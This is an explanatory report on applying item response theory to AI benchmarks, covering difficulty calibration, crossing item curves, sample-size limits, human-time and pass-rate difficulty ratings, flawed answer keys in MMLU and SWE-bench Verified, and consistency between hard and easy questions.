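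All these updates also depend on the mix of models the evaluator starts from. If only one model in twenty had ability 3, a pass on the hard item (without guessing) would raise the predicted chance of passing the easy one from 52 to 66 per cent. This gain is smaller than in the half-and-half case, and the resulting prediction is much less reliable.

### When the harder item is the safer bet

Under Rasch's formula, every model has a better chance on an easier item than on a harder one, which is the invariant item ordering described in the previous section. The 2PL does not guarantee this. For example, one item might have a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and another a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A model of ability 0 passes the first 50 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. At ability 0.67, the chance is 58 per cent on both items, and above that a model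 is more likely to pass the nominally harder one. At ability 2, it passes the harder item 95 per cent of the time and the easier one 73 per cent.

Pass rates would not show this, as with the theorem and the ledgers in the previous section. If abilities follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, half of all models pass the first item and about 35 per cent pass the second, even though the second is easier for every model with an ability above 0.67.

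An evaluator who mixes open-answer and multiple-choice items should expect weak models to do better on some harder items than on easier ones, because they can guess the multiple-choice answers. A model of ability −3 passes an open-answer item of difficulty 0 about 5 per cent of the time but a four-option item of difficulty 2 about 25 per cent of the time.

Analysts can check for crossing without estimating any model's ability. Under Rasch's formula, among models that pass exactly one of two items, the odds that they passed the easier one depend only on the difference in difficulty between the items. For items three units apart, the odds are 20 to 1 among strong and weak models alike. For the crossing pair above, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the nominally easier item at ability 0, but 7.4 to 1 in favour of the other item at ability 2.

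This check also explains the invented table in the first section, where the hard-to-easy inference was right 94 per cent of the time among the stronger models and 70 per cent among the weaker ones. Models that passed only the easy item outnumbered those that passed only the hard one by 16 to 1 in the stronger set and 11 to 1 in the weaker. Each set had just three models that passed only the hard item, so a single pair of Rasch curves could easily produce both ratios. The inference can therefore be much less reliable in one population than in another, even when the order and spacing of the items' difficulties are the same.

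Discrimination also affects how much each result counts towards a model's estimated ability. Under Rasch's formula, two models with the same total on the same test get the same ability estimate. In the 2PL, as Jo and Wilson point out, their estimates can differ if they fail items with different discriminations. With the crossing pair, a model that passes only the steep item gets an estimated ability of about 1.3, and a model that passes only the shallow one gets about −0.4. Every prediction about untested items therefore depends on which formula the analyst chooses.

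### Filling a gap and predicting a new item

The formulas predict a model's result on an item from the model's ability and the item's difficulty, discrimination and perhaps floor. Estimating an item's numbers from the results of models that have attempted it is called calibration. Predicting the result for an empty cell in the response matrix is a very different problem depending on whether the item has been calibrated.

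An evaluator can estimate an algebra problem's difficulty from the results of a hundred models that attempted it. If a new model skipped that problem but attempted forty others, the evaluator can estimate its ability from those forty results. The item response formula then uses both estimates to predict the probability that the new model would solve the skipped problem.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, added adaptive testing to HELM, Stanford's framework for testing language models. They first calibrate the questions with Rasch's formula, then give each new model the questions that are most informative about its ability. When all the models take the same test, their Rasch abilities rank them in the same order as their average scores, as the theory requires. The formula is useful when models have answered different questions,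 because it still puts their abilities on one scale.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten well-chosen items are enough to recover the total score on several of their safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost of testing by 97 to 99 per cent. In a total score, however, an unexpected failure on one item can cancel an unexpected pass on another.

Adaptive testing also makes unexpected failures on easy items harder to find. Under Rasch's formula, an item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. An item it passes 88 per cent of the time gives less than half as much information about its ability. An adaptive test therefore gives a strong model few easy items, and its performance on the rest is assumed rather than observed. A user who infers from success on hard items that a model will pass easy ones would want some easy items put back in, even though they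 add little to the ability estimate.

An item that no model has attempted has no estimated difficulty to put into the formula, but the evaluator can average over the difficulties it might have. Suppose a model has ability 1 and the item's difficulty is equally likely to be −2, 1 or 4. The chances of passing are 95, 50 and 5 per cent, which average to 50 per cent. That is a fair forecast of the pass rate over many such items, but it is much too low for the easiest kind and much too high for the hardest.

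Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026 draws a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on a wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The two can differ, and each needs its own calculation of uncertainty. A tutoring company that wants to know how often a model will get its algebra problems right needs the generalized accuracy, but neither figure would help it decide whether to trust the model with a particular problem.

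Going further requires predicting the new item's difficulty from its content. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tries to do this for tasks carried out by AI agents. It compared predictions for held-out tasks from benchmarks that also supplied training tasks with predictions for tasks from a benchmark left out of training entirely. Predictions were worse for the left-out benchmark. Fitting the item response model by other methods did not close the gap, so better statistics apparently cannot make up for a lack of tested items similar to the new one.

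### Independence and near-copies

The earlier calculation used one hard success. To use several results, analysts multiply their probabilities. This is valid only if the results are locally independent, meaning that among models of equal ability, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Suppose the evaluator's model passes two items of difficulty 3. If the results are locally independent, the second pass raises the chance that the model is one of the abler ones from 91 to 99 per cent, and the predicted chance of passing the easy item from 91 to 95 per cent. If the second item is the first with the names changed, the second pass adds almost no information, but multiplying the probabilities still gives it the full weight of an independent result.

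Shared training data can produce the same double counting among items that look unrelated. If some models trained on a web page containing the answers to thirty questions, they will tend to pass all thirty, while equally able models that never saw the page will pass only some. The formula has one number for ability, so the extra passes raise that number and, with it, the predicted results on other items. Measuring several abilities as if they were one has a similar effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors (how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context) explained most of the variation between models on safety benchmarks. Even models with the same overall score would then tend to pass or fail two refusal items together.

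Similarity between models is a separate problem. The usual calculation of how precisely an item's difficulty is known assumes that each model is an independent test-taker, but Takayama and Shimizu say related language models can violate this assumption. People make new models by adjusting existing ones, so a leaderboard may contain dozens of models derived from the same one. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, started with 1,000 leaderboard models. Of these, 869 were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size.

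That study treats the redundancy as harmless for its item difficulties, though it recalculates every statistic about models with the duplicates removed. Treating it as harmless seems too generous. If models within a combination behaved almost identically, the effective sample would be nearer 50 than 1,000, and the standard errors (the usual measure of uncertainty in an estimate) should be about four and a half times as large. A large family can also shift the difficulties themselves. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 models descend from a parent that was trained on the answer to an item, and always pass it, while the other 700 pass it 40 per cent of the time. The overall pass rate would be 58 per cent, so an evaluator whose model comes from another family would underestimate how hard the item is for that model.

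### How many models an estimate needs

Takayama and Shimizu stress that how precisely an item's difficulty can be estimated depends mainly on how many distinct models have attempted it. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in that model's result but does not increase the number of models tested.

Under Rasch's formula, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 0.2 units with 100 models and about 0.5 with 15, assuming that the abilities are already known and that every model has an even chance of passing the item. If each model has only a 5 per cent chance, these figures rise to about 0.5 and 1.2, so difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest items. In practice the abilities are estimates too, which adds error. The 2PL needs more data because it also estimates a slope for every item.

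Analysts often want at least 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL fit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites this rule of thumb, then tries the formula with 15 models. The fit was unstable, even with a penalty that kept the discriminations in a reasonable range. Estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. A gap of even ten units between a model's ability and an item's difficulty implies near-certainty about whether the model will get the item right, which 15 results per item cannot support. Rasch's formula gave a stable fit to the same results and ranked the models in the same order as their raw scores.

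Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations in which the true abilities and difficulties were known. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three common item response models. They then tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods, across 18,000 conditions.

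- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of abilities and finds the item parameters that make the observed results most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large sample of parameter values that are plausible given the results.
- Variational inference approximates the range of plausible values with simpler distributions, which is faster.
- A pseudo-Siamese network trains one neural network to estimate abilities and another to estimate item parameters.

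The classical methods can become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scale can give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few AI models or when their abilities don't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI testing, where a benchmark may have thousands of items and a few dozen models, some bunched at the top and others far below. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the reliability of item response models has to be established for the size and shape of each sample, not that they are useless for AI.

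*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the neural method and applied it to 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The network predicted held-out results correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 71 or 72 per cent for four older ways of fitting the same four-parameter formula. This tested how well the network fills gaps in an existing set of results, and it has to be retrained before it can handle a new item.

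The researchers estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items, more than 167,000 in total, from about three results per parameter. A rival neural method that used only a difficulty for each item was right 79.7 per cent of the time, so the extra parameters may have contributed very little to the predictions. When the researchers re-estimated the parameters from random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at between 0.74 and 0.95. However, the results came from the same 12 models each time, so this doesn't show how the estimates would change with other models.

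With 12 models, a high difficulty seems especially hard to distinguish from a low ceiling. Strong models may fail an item because it is very hard, in which case a better model will pass it, or because its answer key is wrong, in which case no improvement will help. The four-parameter formula represents the first case with a high difficulty, b, and the second with a low ceiling. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that few items had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3, and they concluded that current benchmarks are too easy for the top models. Part of this pattern may arise because the formula can account for strong models' failures with low ceilings instead of high difficulties. A forecaster who used these estimates would then expect better models to keep failing items that they might pass.

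Leaving out a guessing parameter can also distort difficulty estimates. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* fits the 2PL, which has no such parameter, to four-option questions. Its difficulty estimates run up to 7.12, although no model has an estimated ability above 3.14. If every model guesses on an item, the pass rate is 25 per cent at all abilities. The 2PL can only fit this with a nearly flat curve. With a discrimination of 0.15, for example, the difficulty would be about 7. Some of the items with the highest difficulty estimates may therefore be ones where ability makes no difference to the pass rate.

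Predictions are also too confident when they ignore errors in the estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the neural method and the older ones it competed with gave single best estimates with no margin of error, and it proposes a way to add one. Suppose the best estimate puts a model's ability two units above an item's difficulty, but the true gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 units. The model's chance of passing is then about 80 per cent, not the 88 per cent implied by the best estimate.

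Even a large, well-fitted sample may leave out the kind of model whose performance we want to predict. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* calibrated its questions on just over 100 models, all openly available and with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Anyone who applies those difficulties to a leading commercial model is assuming that the questions that are hard for much smaller models are also hard for it.

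### Items that suit some models better than others

Under the 2PL, the order of items from most to least likely to be answered correctly can differ between models. But all three formulas put the models in the same order on every item, so they cannot reproduce the reversals between pairs of models that the previous section described in BIG-Bench Hard.

The most extreme cases that Luo and colleagues describe come from a task about who is telling the truth. One model answered correctly all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse. Both scored about half overall, and a formula that assigns each model a single ability would give them much the same chance of getting any item in the task right. A third model was right on 91 per cent of the "Yes" items and 92 per cent of the "No" items, so a single number summarises its results with little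 loss. The first two models presumably each gave the same answer every time, though the data record only whether each answer was right.

The map that Luo and colleagues use to allow for such patterns comes from the latent space item response model (LSIRM). With difficulty in place of their "easiness", the formula is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − d)))

where d is the distance on the map between this model and this item. Take a model of ability 2. An item of difficulty 0 at a distance of 3 gives it a 27 per cent chance, and an item of difficulty 1 at a distance of 0.5 gives it a 62 per cent chance. The harder item is the better bet for this model, while a model placed elsewhere on the map could find the reverse.

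A formula with more parameters will fit past results more closely, so it should be tested on results left out of the fit. Luo and colleagues took 100 language models and hid about a tenth of their results in each of ten overlapping trials. They compared the formula with a version that lacked the map but already allowed each model to be better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials. The average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, fell from 0.354 to 0.332, meaning that the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 70 to 72 per cent. The improvement was small, perhaps because the comparison version already accounted for the differences between "Yes" and "No" items.

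Disagreement between two models is weaker evidence against a one-ability formula than it may seem. Luo and colleagues point to two models whose totals differ by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, although exactly one of them is right on 2,158 items (37 per cent). But two models of identical ability, each with an independent 56 per cent chance of passing any given item, would disagree on about 49 per cent. Items of varied difficulty would lower that figure, so a one-ability formula might well produce the observed disagreement. It cannot, however, produce a pattern in which one model's successes cluster on items with a particular correct answer.

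Subtracting an estimate of that pattern changes the rankings a great deal. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of each score that their formula linked to the correct answer, one of those two models fell from 396th place to 814th out of 1,348, and the other rose from 344th to 97th. It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better. In a separate trial with 17 models, adjusting for option labels such as A and B lowered the ranking's correlation with the one based on the full text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88. An evaluator who cares about a particular use would do better to score answers as that use requires than to correct the scores afterwards.

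The map cannot help with a new item until some models have attempted it, because before then the item has no estimated difficulty or position. A model with ability far above the item's difficulty could still be far from it on the map. Luo and colleagues tested the map only on missing results for models and items already in the data, where other results had already determined every position.

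## Where difficulty ratings come from

The formulas in the previous section estimate an item's difficulty from the results of the models that attempted it. Evaluators can also rank items by how long people take to complete them, how many people get them right, or whether one task contains another. Some of these rankings predict the next model's results much better than others.

### Human working time

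The time a person takes to finish a task is an easily understood measure of its difficulty, and evaluators can collect it without running a model. If a model usually finishes tasks that take people two hours, an evaluator may reasonably expect it to finish most tasks that take them twenty minutes. METR, a research organisation that describes AI systems by the length of task they can finish, collects times from people who know the field but are new to the particular task, which is slow and expensive.

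Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to recover human times from model results instead. They combined passes and failures from five benchmarks:

- METR's 170 tasks, which range from single computer actions to AI research
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software
- MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions
- GDPval, which covers professional work from 44 occupations
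- Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles

About half the cells of the response matrix had a result. The researchers fitted the 2PL model to all five benchmarks together, then used METR's tasks to fit a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human completion time.

The line has an R² of 0.81, so difficulty accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in log time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder takes a person about 11.5 times as long.

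The wide range of task lengths in METR's data raises the R². Suppose a typical task takes ten times as long as the average, or a tenth as long. With an R² of 0.81, task times estimated from difficulty would still typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. Difficulty ratings could then distinguish a ten-second task from a day-long one very reliably, but still often rate a one-hour task as harder than a two-hour one.

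On Cybench, the researchers compared their predicted times with the times the first human solvers took. R² was only 0.45, although 92.3 per cent of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded time. They left out every task that no model had solved, because they couldn't reliably estimate the difficulty of those tasks. The comparison therefore excludes the hardest tasks, whose times a forecaster would most like to know.

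SWE-bench Verified has only four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median prediction rose with each category. However, only a handful of models attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and the conversion from difficulty to time on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on those models.

Tasks that take people equally long can also differ in how much a model's chances improve as the tasks get shorter. Liu and colleagues put this property, called discrimination, at 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing two-hour tasks of both kinds. On 53-minute tasks, which are one unit easier, it would pass 98 per cent of METR's and 75 per cent of GDPval's. It would pass about 88 per cent of 80-minute METR tasks, so it would do better on those than on the shorter GDPval tasks.

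Time is a poor guide to difficulty when a task depends mainly on knowledge. Someone who knows when a treaty was signed can answer in two seconds, but anyone else could think all day without working it out. Liu and colleagues leave knowledge-heavy tests to future work. Time is also a poor guide for our accountant's ledger, which is long but never difficult.

### Human pass rates and ratings

Mathematics competitions publish the percentage of contestants who solved each problem. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues converted these percentages into difficulty scores using Rasch's formula with a guessing parameter. For programming problems and chess puzzles, they treated each attempt as a game between a person and a problem, and rated both with a system designed for chess players. On their mathematics scale, a question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores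 0.13, while one about how many different integers a 16-by-16 table can contain, under certain restrictions, scores 0.78.

A human pass rate shows how hard an item was for the people who attempted it. A rate of 40 per cent at an elite university's competition indicates a harder problem than the same rate in a contest for 13-year-olds, so putting both problems on a common scale requires knowing how much stronger one group is. Contestants may also fail the last problem on a paper because they ran out of time. For a model with no time limit, that problem might be no harder than the one before it.

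In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes, which are simple formulas that try to predict a problem's difficulty rating from a language model's internal activity just after it has processed the problem. Across 60 models, the best probes' rankings correlated with the human-based ratings at 0.88 for competition mathematics problems and 0.81 for programming problems. For GSM8K, whose ratings Ding and colleagues had derived from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

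Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models, but the two kinds of rating cover different problems. The human ratings are for competition problems, which range from school contests to very hard university-run ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the contest. The model-based ratings are for GSM8K, which contains only grade-school word problems that are more alike and therefore harder to rank. Rating the same problems both ways would show whether the conclusion holds.

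They also followed one small model as they trained it to solve mathematics problems. The probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while those for model-based difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. This may be because ratings derived from older models describe difficulties that a better model no longer has, but the result comes from a single training run. Even a perfect probe would show only that a model can tell which problems people find hard, and the model might still fail different ones.

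### Model pass rates and their circularity

Model pass rates are easy to obtain because leaderboards already contain them, and they measure difficulty for models rather than for people. But a difficulty order built from pass rates will partly fit the results it was built from, whatever those results are. If item A ranks as easier than item B because more models passed it, then the models in those results that passed only A must outnumber those that passed only B.

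Suppose 60 of 100 models belong to one family and pass A but fail B, while the other 40 belong to a second family and pass B but fail A. A has the higher pass rate, so it ranks as easier, but that ranking is wrong for any new model from the second family.

If we tossed a coin to decide whether each of 100 models passed each item, some items would still get more passes than others, and we could rank them from easy to hard. The ranking would match the average results of those 100 models but wouldn't help predict which items another model would pass.

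Evaluators can avoid this by estimating the difficulty order from some models and testing it on others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* does so for MMLU's 14,042 general-knowledge items. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of its 1,000 models correlate at 0.992, so the order is certainly not random. But so many of the models are related that most models in one half probably have close relatives in the other.

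Comparing difficulties across model generations is a closer test of how well they predict the next model's results. Difficulties from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama-2, correlate at 0.832 with those from 606 later ones, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2. Estimation error alone would lower a perfect correlation only to 0.967. If difficulties follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.832 means that about 19 per cent of item pairs switch order between the two groups, compared with about 8 per cent from estimation error alone. Even the later models are now old, and all 1,000 models have openly available weights, so the order may have changed more for today's leading commercial models.

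Raw pass rates also depend on which models were tested. METR's results include models as weak as GPT-2, while much more capable systems attempted SWE-bench Verified. A task that half of the strong group passes is harder than one that half of the weak group passes. When Liu and colleagues predicted human completion times from raw pass rates, the predictions for SWE-bench Verified were consistently too short. An item response model reduces this problem by accounting for the ability of the systems that attempted each task, but it can't remove the circularity.

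The MMLU audit tested whether the wording of a question predicts its difficulty, which would help us check the order. Nine features of the wording, including the depth of reasoning, the sentence structure and the density of names, explained about 3 per cent of the variation in difficulty on items left out of the fit. A neural text encoder that read the question and the answer options explained 13 per cent, and the item's subject alone explained 14 per cent. These methods apparently can't detect most of what makes an MMLU question hard for models from its text. Another possible approach is to rate how much of each ability an item demands.

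How each feature relates to difficulty also varies by subject. In science and mathematics, questions with a higher density of names tend to be harder, while in other subjects the density makes no difference. Of the nine contrasts, only this one passed the audit's strictest test.

The audit concludes that MMLU does not measure a single interchangeable ability. It estimates a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects, and a formula with two abilities predicted hidden results better than a formula with one. Across the 703,696 hidden results, however, the second ability raised the typical probability given to the actual answer by only about 0.03 per cent of its value, so one ability would do nearly as well for most predictions about these models.

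### When one task contains another

Some outcomes can be ranked by difficulty without data. MLE-bench asks an AI agent to enter past competitions from the website Kaggle. Liu and colleagues scored each entry on whether it was valid, whether it beat the median on the leaderboard and whether it earned a medal. In any single attempt, only a valid entry can earn a medal, whichever model is being tested.

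The estimated human times fit this order. A valid entry would take from under a minute to several hours, while most medals would take between 4 and 64 hours.

Logical nesting gives certainty about results, but much less about capability. An agent might train an excellent model and then put the wrong column name in its output file. The entry would be invalid and win no medal, though the agent may be very good at machine learning. An evaluator who used submitting a valid entry as a proxy task would wrongly conclude that the agent lacks the harder skill.

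If a task requires a certain step, a model that completes the task 80 per cent of the time must complete that step at least 80 per cent of the time during the task. It may succeed less often when given the step alone, with a different prompt and without the surrounding material.

Nested results also violate the assumption of local independence. Liu and colleagues treated each competition's three results as separate tasks, turning 38 competitions into 114 tasks, so one wrong column name counts as three failures.

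### The same questions in another language

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used translated school mathematics questions and also tested 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. It fitted Rasch's formula separately for each language and compared the results with English using differential item functioning, which here means that a question became harder or easier in translation by more than the questions in that language did overall.

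Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in English. If their difficulties in Swahili are 1, 2 and 3, Swahili is harder for these models, but every question's difficulty has risen by the same amount, so there is no differential item functioning. If the difficulties are instead 1, 4 and 3, the middle question's has risen two units more than the others, making it the hardest. Success on the third question is then much weaker evidence of success on the second in Swahili than in English.

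Nobody knows in advance how much harder Swahili is, and Rasch's formula sets a separate zero point for each language. The researchers therefore chose as anchors the quarter of items whose rank changed least across all the languages. They used these anchors to line up the English and Swahili scales, then tested whether each remaining item had shifted.

| Language compared with English | Tested items with a significant shift | Average size of shift, in units of difficulty |
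|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

If an item became 1.05 units harder, a model's chance of answering it correctly would fall from 50 to 26 per cent, and if it became 2.67 units harder, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. Estimation error makes these average shifts somewhat too large, because it makes even a perfectly stable item appear to shift in one direction or the other.

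The percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had shifted, the rates for the whole set of questions would be about 16 per cent for Spanish and 52 per cent for Swahili. The Swahili figure also depends more on the choice of anchors. When most questions shift relative to the anchors, it is hard to tell whether those questions became harder or the anchors were unusually easy to translate.

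The order of questions by difficulty is more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Yet science, technology and mathematics have the highest rate of statistically significant shifts in difficulty, at 45 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the humanities. Perhaps the difficulties of science questions are estimated more precisely, so smaller shifts reach significance. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't assume that a mathematics question keeps the same difficulty rank in every language just because its numbers don't change.

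The relative difficulty of items can also shift between model families, even without translation. The MMLU audit grouped models of similar overall ability and compared the Llama family with three others on the English questions. It flagged 30 per cent of items for Yi, 43 per cent for Mixtral and 45 per cent for Solar. A difficulty order derived mostly from Llama models therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a Mixtral model, even in English. These rates are not directly comparable with those for languages, because the audit used a different test.

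### Items that look hard because they are broken

A wrong answer key makes an item look hard, because models that find the right answer are marked wrong. Reviewers rechecked 5,984 of MMLU's items and found errors in 374. In the audit, the faulty items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. Land and Bikel explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) that when strong models keep missing the official answer, the 2PL and 3PL item response models can account for it only through the item's difficulty or discrimination. Statistical screening can pick out many such items, but somebody still has to confirm that the key is wrong.

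Software benchmarks can have a different flaw. Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a real bug report, and a model's repair must pass hidden tests. Some of those tests reject correct repairs, for example because they check details that the problem statement never mentions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the final set contains 500 of them.

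OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers recruited by OpenAI reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4 per cent figure is not the error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these problems for the difficulty o3 had with them.

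If the flawed tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score at most 84 per cent. The tests would cause a third of the failures for a model that failed 250 problems, including all 82 flawed ones, and 82 per cent for a model that failed only 100. Scores would level off as models improved, and an evaluator could easily mistake this ceiling for a limit on the models' ability.

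Models can get past this ceiling without being better programmers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, presumably because they had seen them in training. A model that reproduces the original fix will pass even if the test is unreasonable. The item response model would then treat a pass on one of the "hardest" problems as evidence of very high ability, and predict success on easier problems that the AI model has never seen.

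A broken benchmark item looks different depending on how difficulty is rated. If items are ranked by model pass rates, the broken item appears among the hardest, and failing it seems natural. If they are ranked by how long humans take, the same item might count as fifteen minutes of work, so a model that fails it but passes four-hour items appears unreliable on easy work. Comparing the two rankings therefore helps find items that may be broken, since an item that is quick for humans but that almost every strong model fails is worth checking.

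Replacing the benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a substitute, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

Errors are especially hard to catch in problems that few people can solve. Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, in June 2026. When every model fails such a problem, the results look the same whether the problem is too hard for them or the official answer is wrong. A forecaster who assumes the problem is too hard will place it above every current model's ability and expect slightly better models to fail it too. Correcting the answer can turn recorded failures into passes and raise the estimated ability of models that have not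 changed.

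## Does success on hard items imply success on easier ones?

A model that passes the harder of two items may fail the easier one, even when the answer keys are right and the difficulty order is sensible. Since 2024, researchers have been testing how often this happens. Strong models usually pass the easier item, but mainly because they pass most easy items anyway. They still fail some tasks that almost any adult can do, and no single cause explains all of these failures.

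### Hard questions that contain easy ones

The most direct test is ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 pairs of questions that Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024). The easy question in each pair came from an existing benchmark and was a three-step school arithmetic problem, a short programming exercise, or an instruction with one constraint, such as a maximum number of words. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions, and human annotators chose the best one and corrected it. The steps or knowledge needed for the easy question had to be a proper subset of those needed for the hard one.

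In one pair of questions, John has two houses with three bedrooms each. The easy question asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. The obvious way to count the windows requires counting the bedrooms first, so nobody has to rate the difficulty of either question.

Yang and colleagues asked each model the same questions repeatedly to estimate its chance of answering each one correctly. They then calculated a consistency score, the chance that the model passes an easy question given that it has passed the hard version:

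CS = Σ P(aᵢ) P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the model's chances of correctly answering the easy and hard questions in pair i, and the sums run over all pairs. The score averages P(aᵢ) across pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose hard question the model usually answers correctly.

Suppose a model always passes one easy question and passes another 60 per cent of the time, so its easy accuracy is 80 per cent. If it passes the matching hard questions 90 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively, its score is 1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 96 per cent. Swapping the two hard pass rates would lower the score to 64 per cent. If both were 50 per cent, the score would be 80 per cent, the same as its easy accuracy, because a pass on a hard question would be equally likely to come from either pair.

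A consistency score therefore means little without the model's overall accuracy on the easy questions for comparison. The last column below shows how much higher that accuracy is when the model passes the paired hard question, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. This is the same ratio as the scalability coefficient H for two items, but calculated for one model on many pairs instead of many models on one pair.

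| Model and subject | Easy accuracy | Consistency score | Points added by the hard pass | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, code | 85.5% | 88.1% | 2.6 | 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 84.2% | 91.8% | 7.6 | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.6 | 16% |
| Claude-3 Opus, mathematics | 96.5% | 96.6% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat, code | 14.9% | 63.1% | 48.2 | 57% |
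| Llama2-7B-Chat, mathematics | 34.3% | 57.9% | 23.6 | 36% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, passing the hard question barely raised the chance of passing the easy one in mathematics, and raised it only a little in code. Predicting a pass on every easy question would have been right nearly as often as predicting one only after a hard pass. For Llama2-7B-Chat, a hard pass in mathematics was much more informative, raising the chance of an easy pass from about one in three to nearly three in five. Predicting an easy pass from a hard one would still be wrong 42 per cent of the time, and could seldom be done, since the model passed only 4.7 per cent of the hard mathematics questions.

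Users may see the stronger model pass a hard question and fail an easier one more often than the weaker model does. In code, GPT-4 Turbo would do this in about 10 per cent of paired attempts, compared with about 4 per cent for Llama2-7B-Chat. The weaker model has fewer chances to do so because it rarely passes a hard question.

A model can score below 100 per cent even if it is more likely to solve the easy question in every pair, because it will sometimes fail the easy question and solve the hard one by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the highest score a model could reach if its chance of solving each easy question were a fixed amount above its chance on the hard version. For GPT-4 Turbo in code, that ceiling is 93.0 per cent, and the model's score is about a third of the way from its accuracy on easy questions to the ceiling. Llama2-70B-Chat, a weaker model, has a lower score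 of 74.7 per cent but is 81.5 per cent of the way to its own ceiling, so by this measure it is more consistent for its ability.

The study has no human results. It assumes that people would score 100 per cent apart from careless mistakes, but how often people and models make such mistakes is one of the things we would want to compare. The easy questions are public and the hard ones were new, so some models had probably seen the easy ones in training. OpenAI reported that a quarter of the programming exercises had leaked into GPT-4's training data. Leaked easy questions raise the consistency score, so the true figures may be lower.

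### Items that people find easy

Nested pairs are laborious to write, and most other studies instead compare models' performance with how hard the items are for people. Lexin Zhou and colleagues did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, local geography, science questions and reformatting information. For each task, they chose a feature that makes items harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and calibrated it against people's expectations of difficulty.

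The models did better on items that people expected to be easy, but neither greater size nor more training to follow instructions produced a range of easy items on which they made no errors. Zero errors is a strict standard. A model that adds correctly 999 times in 1,000 will fail it if asked enough questions, though it might still be accurate enough for an accountant. Users therefore can't assume that easy items are safe without checking, but they also need to know the error rate.

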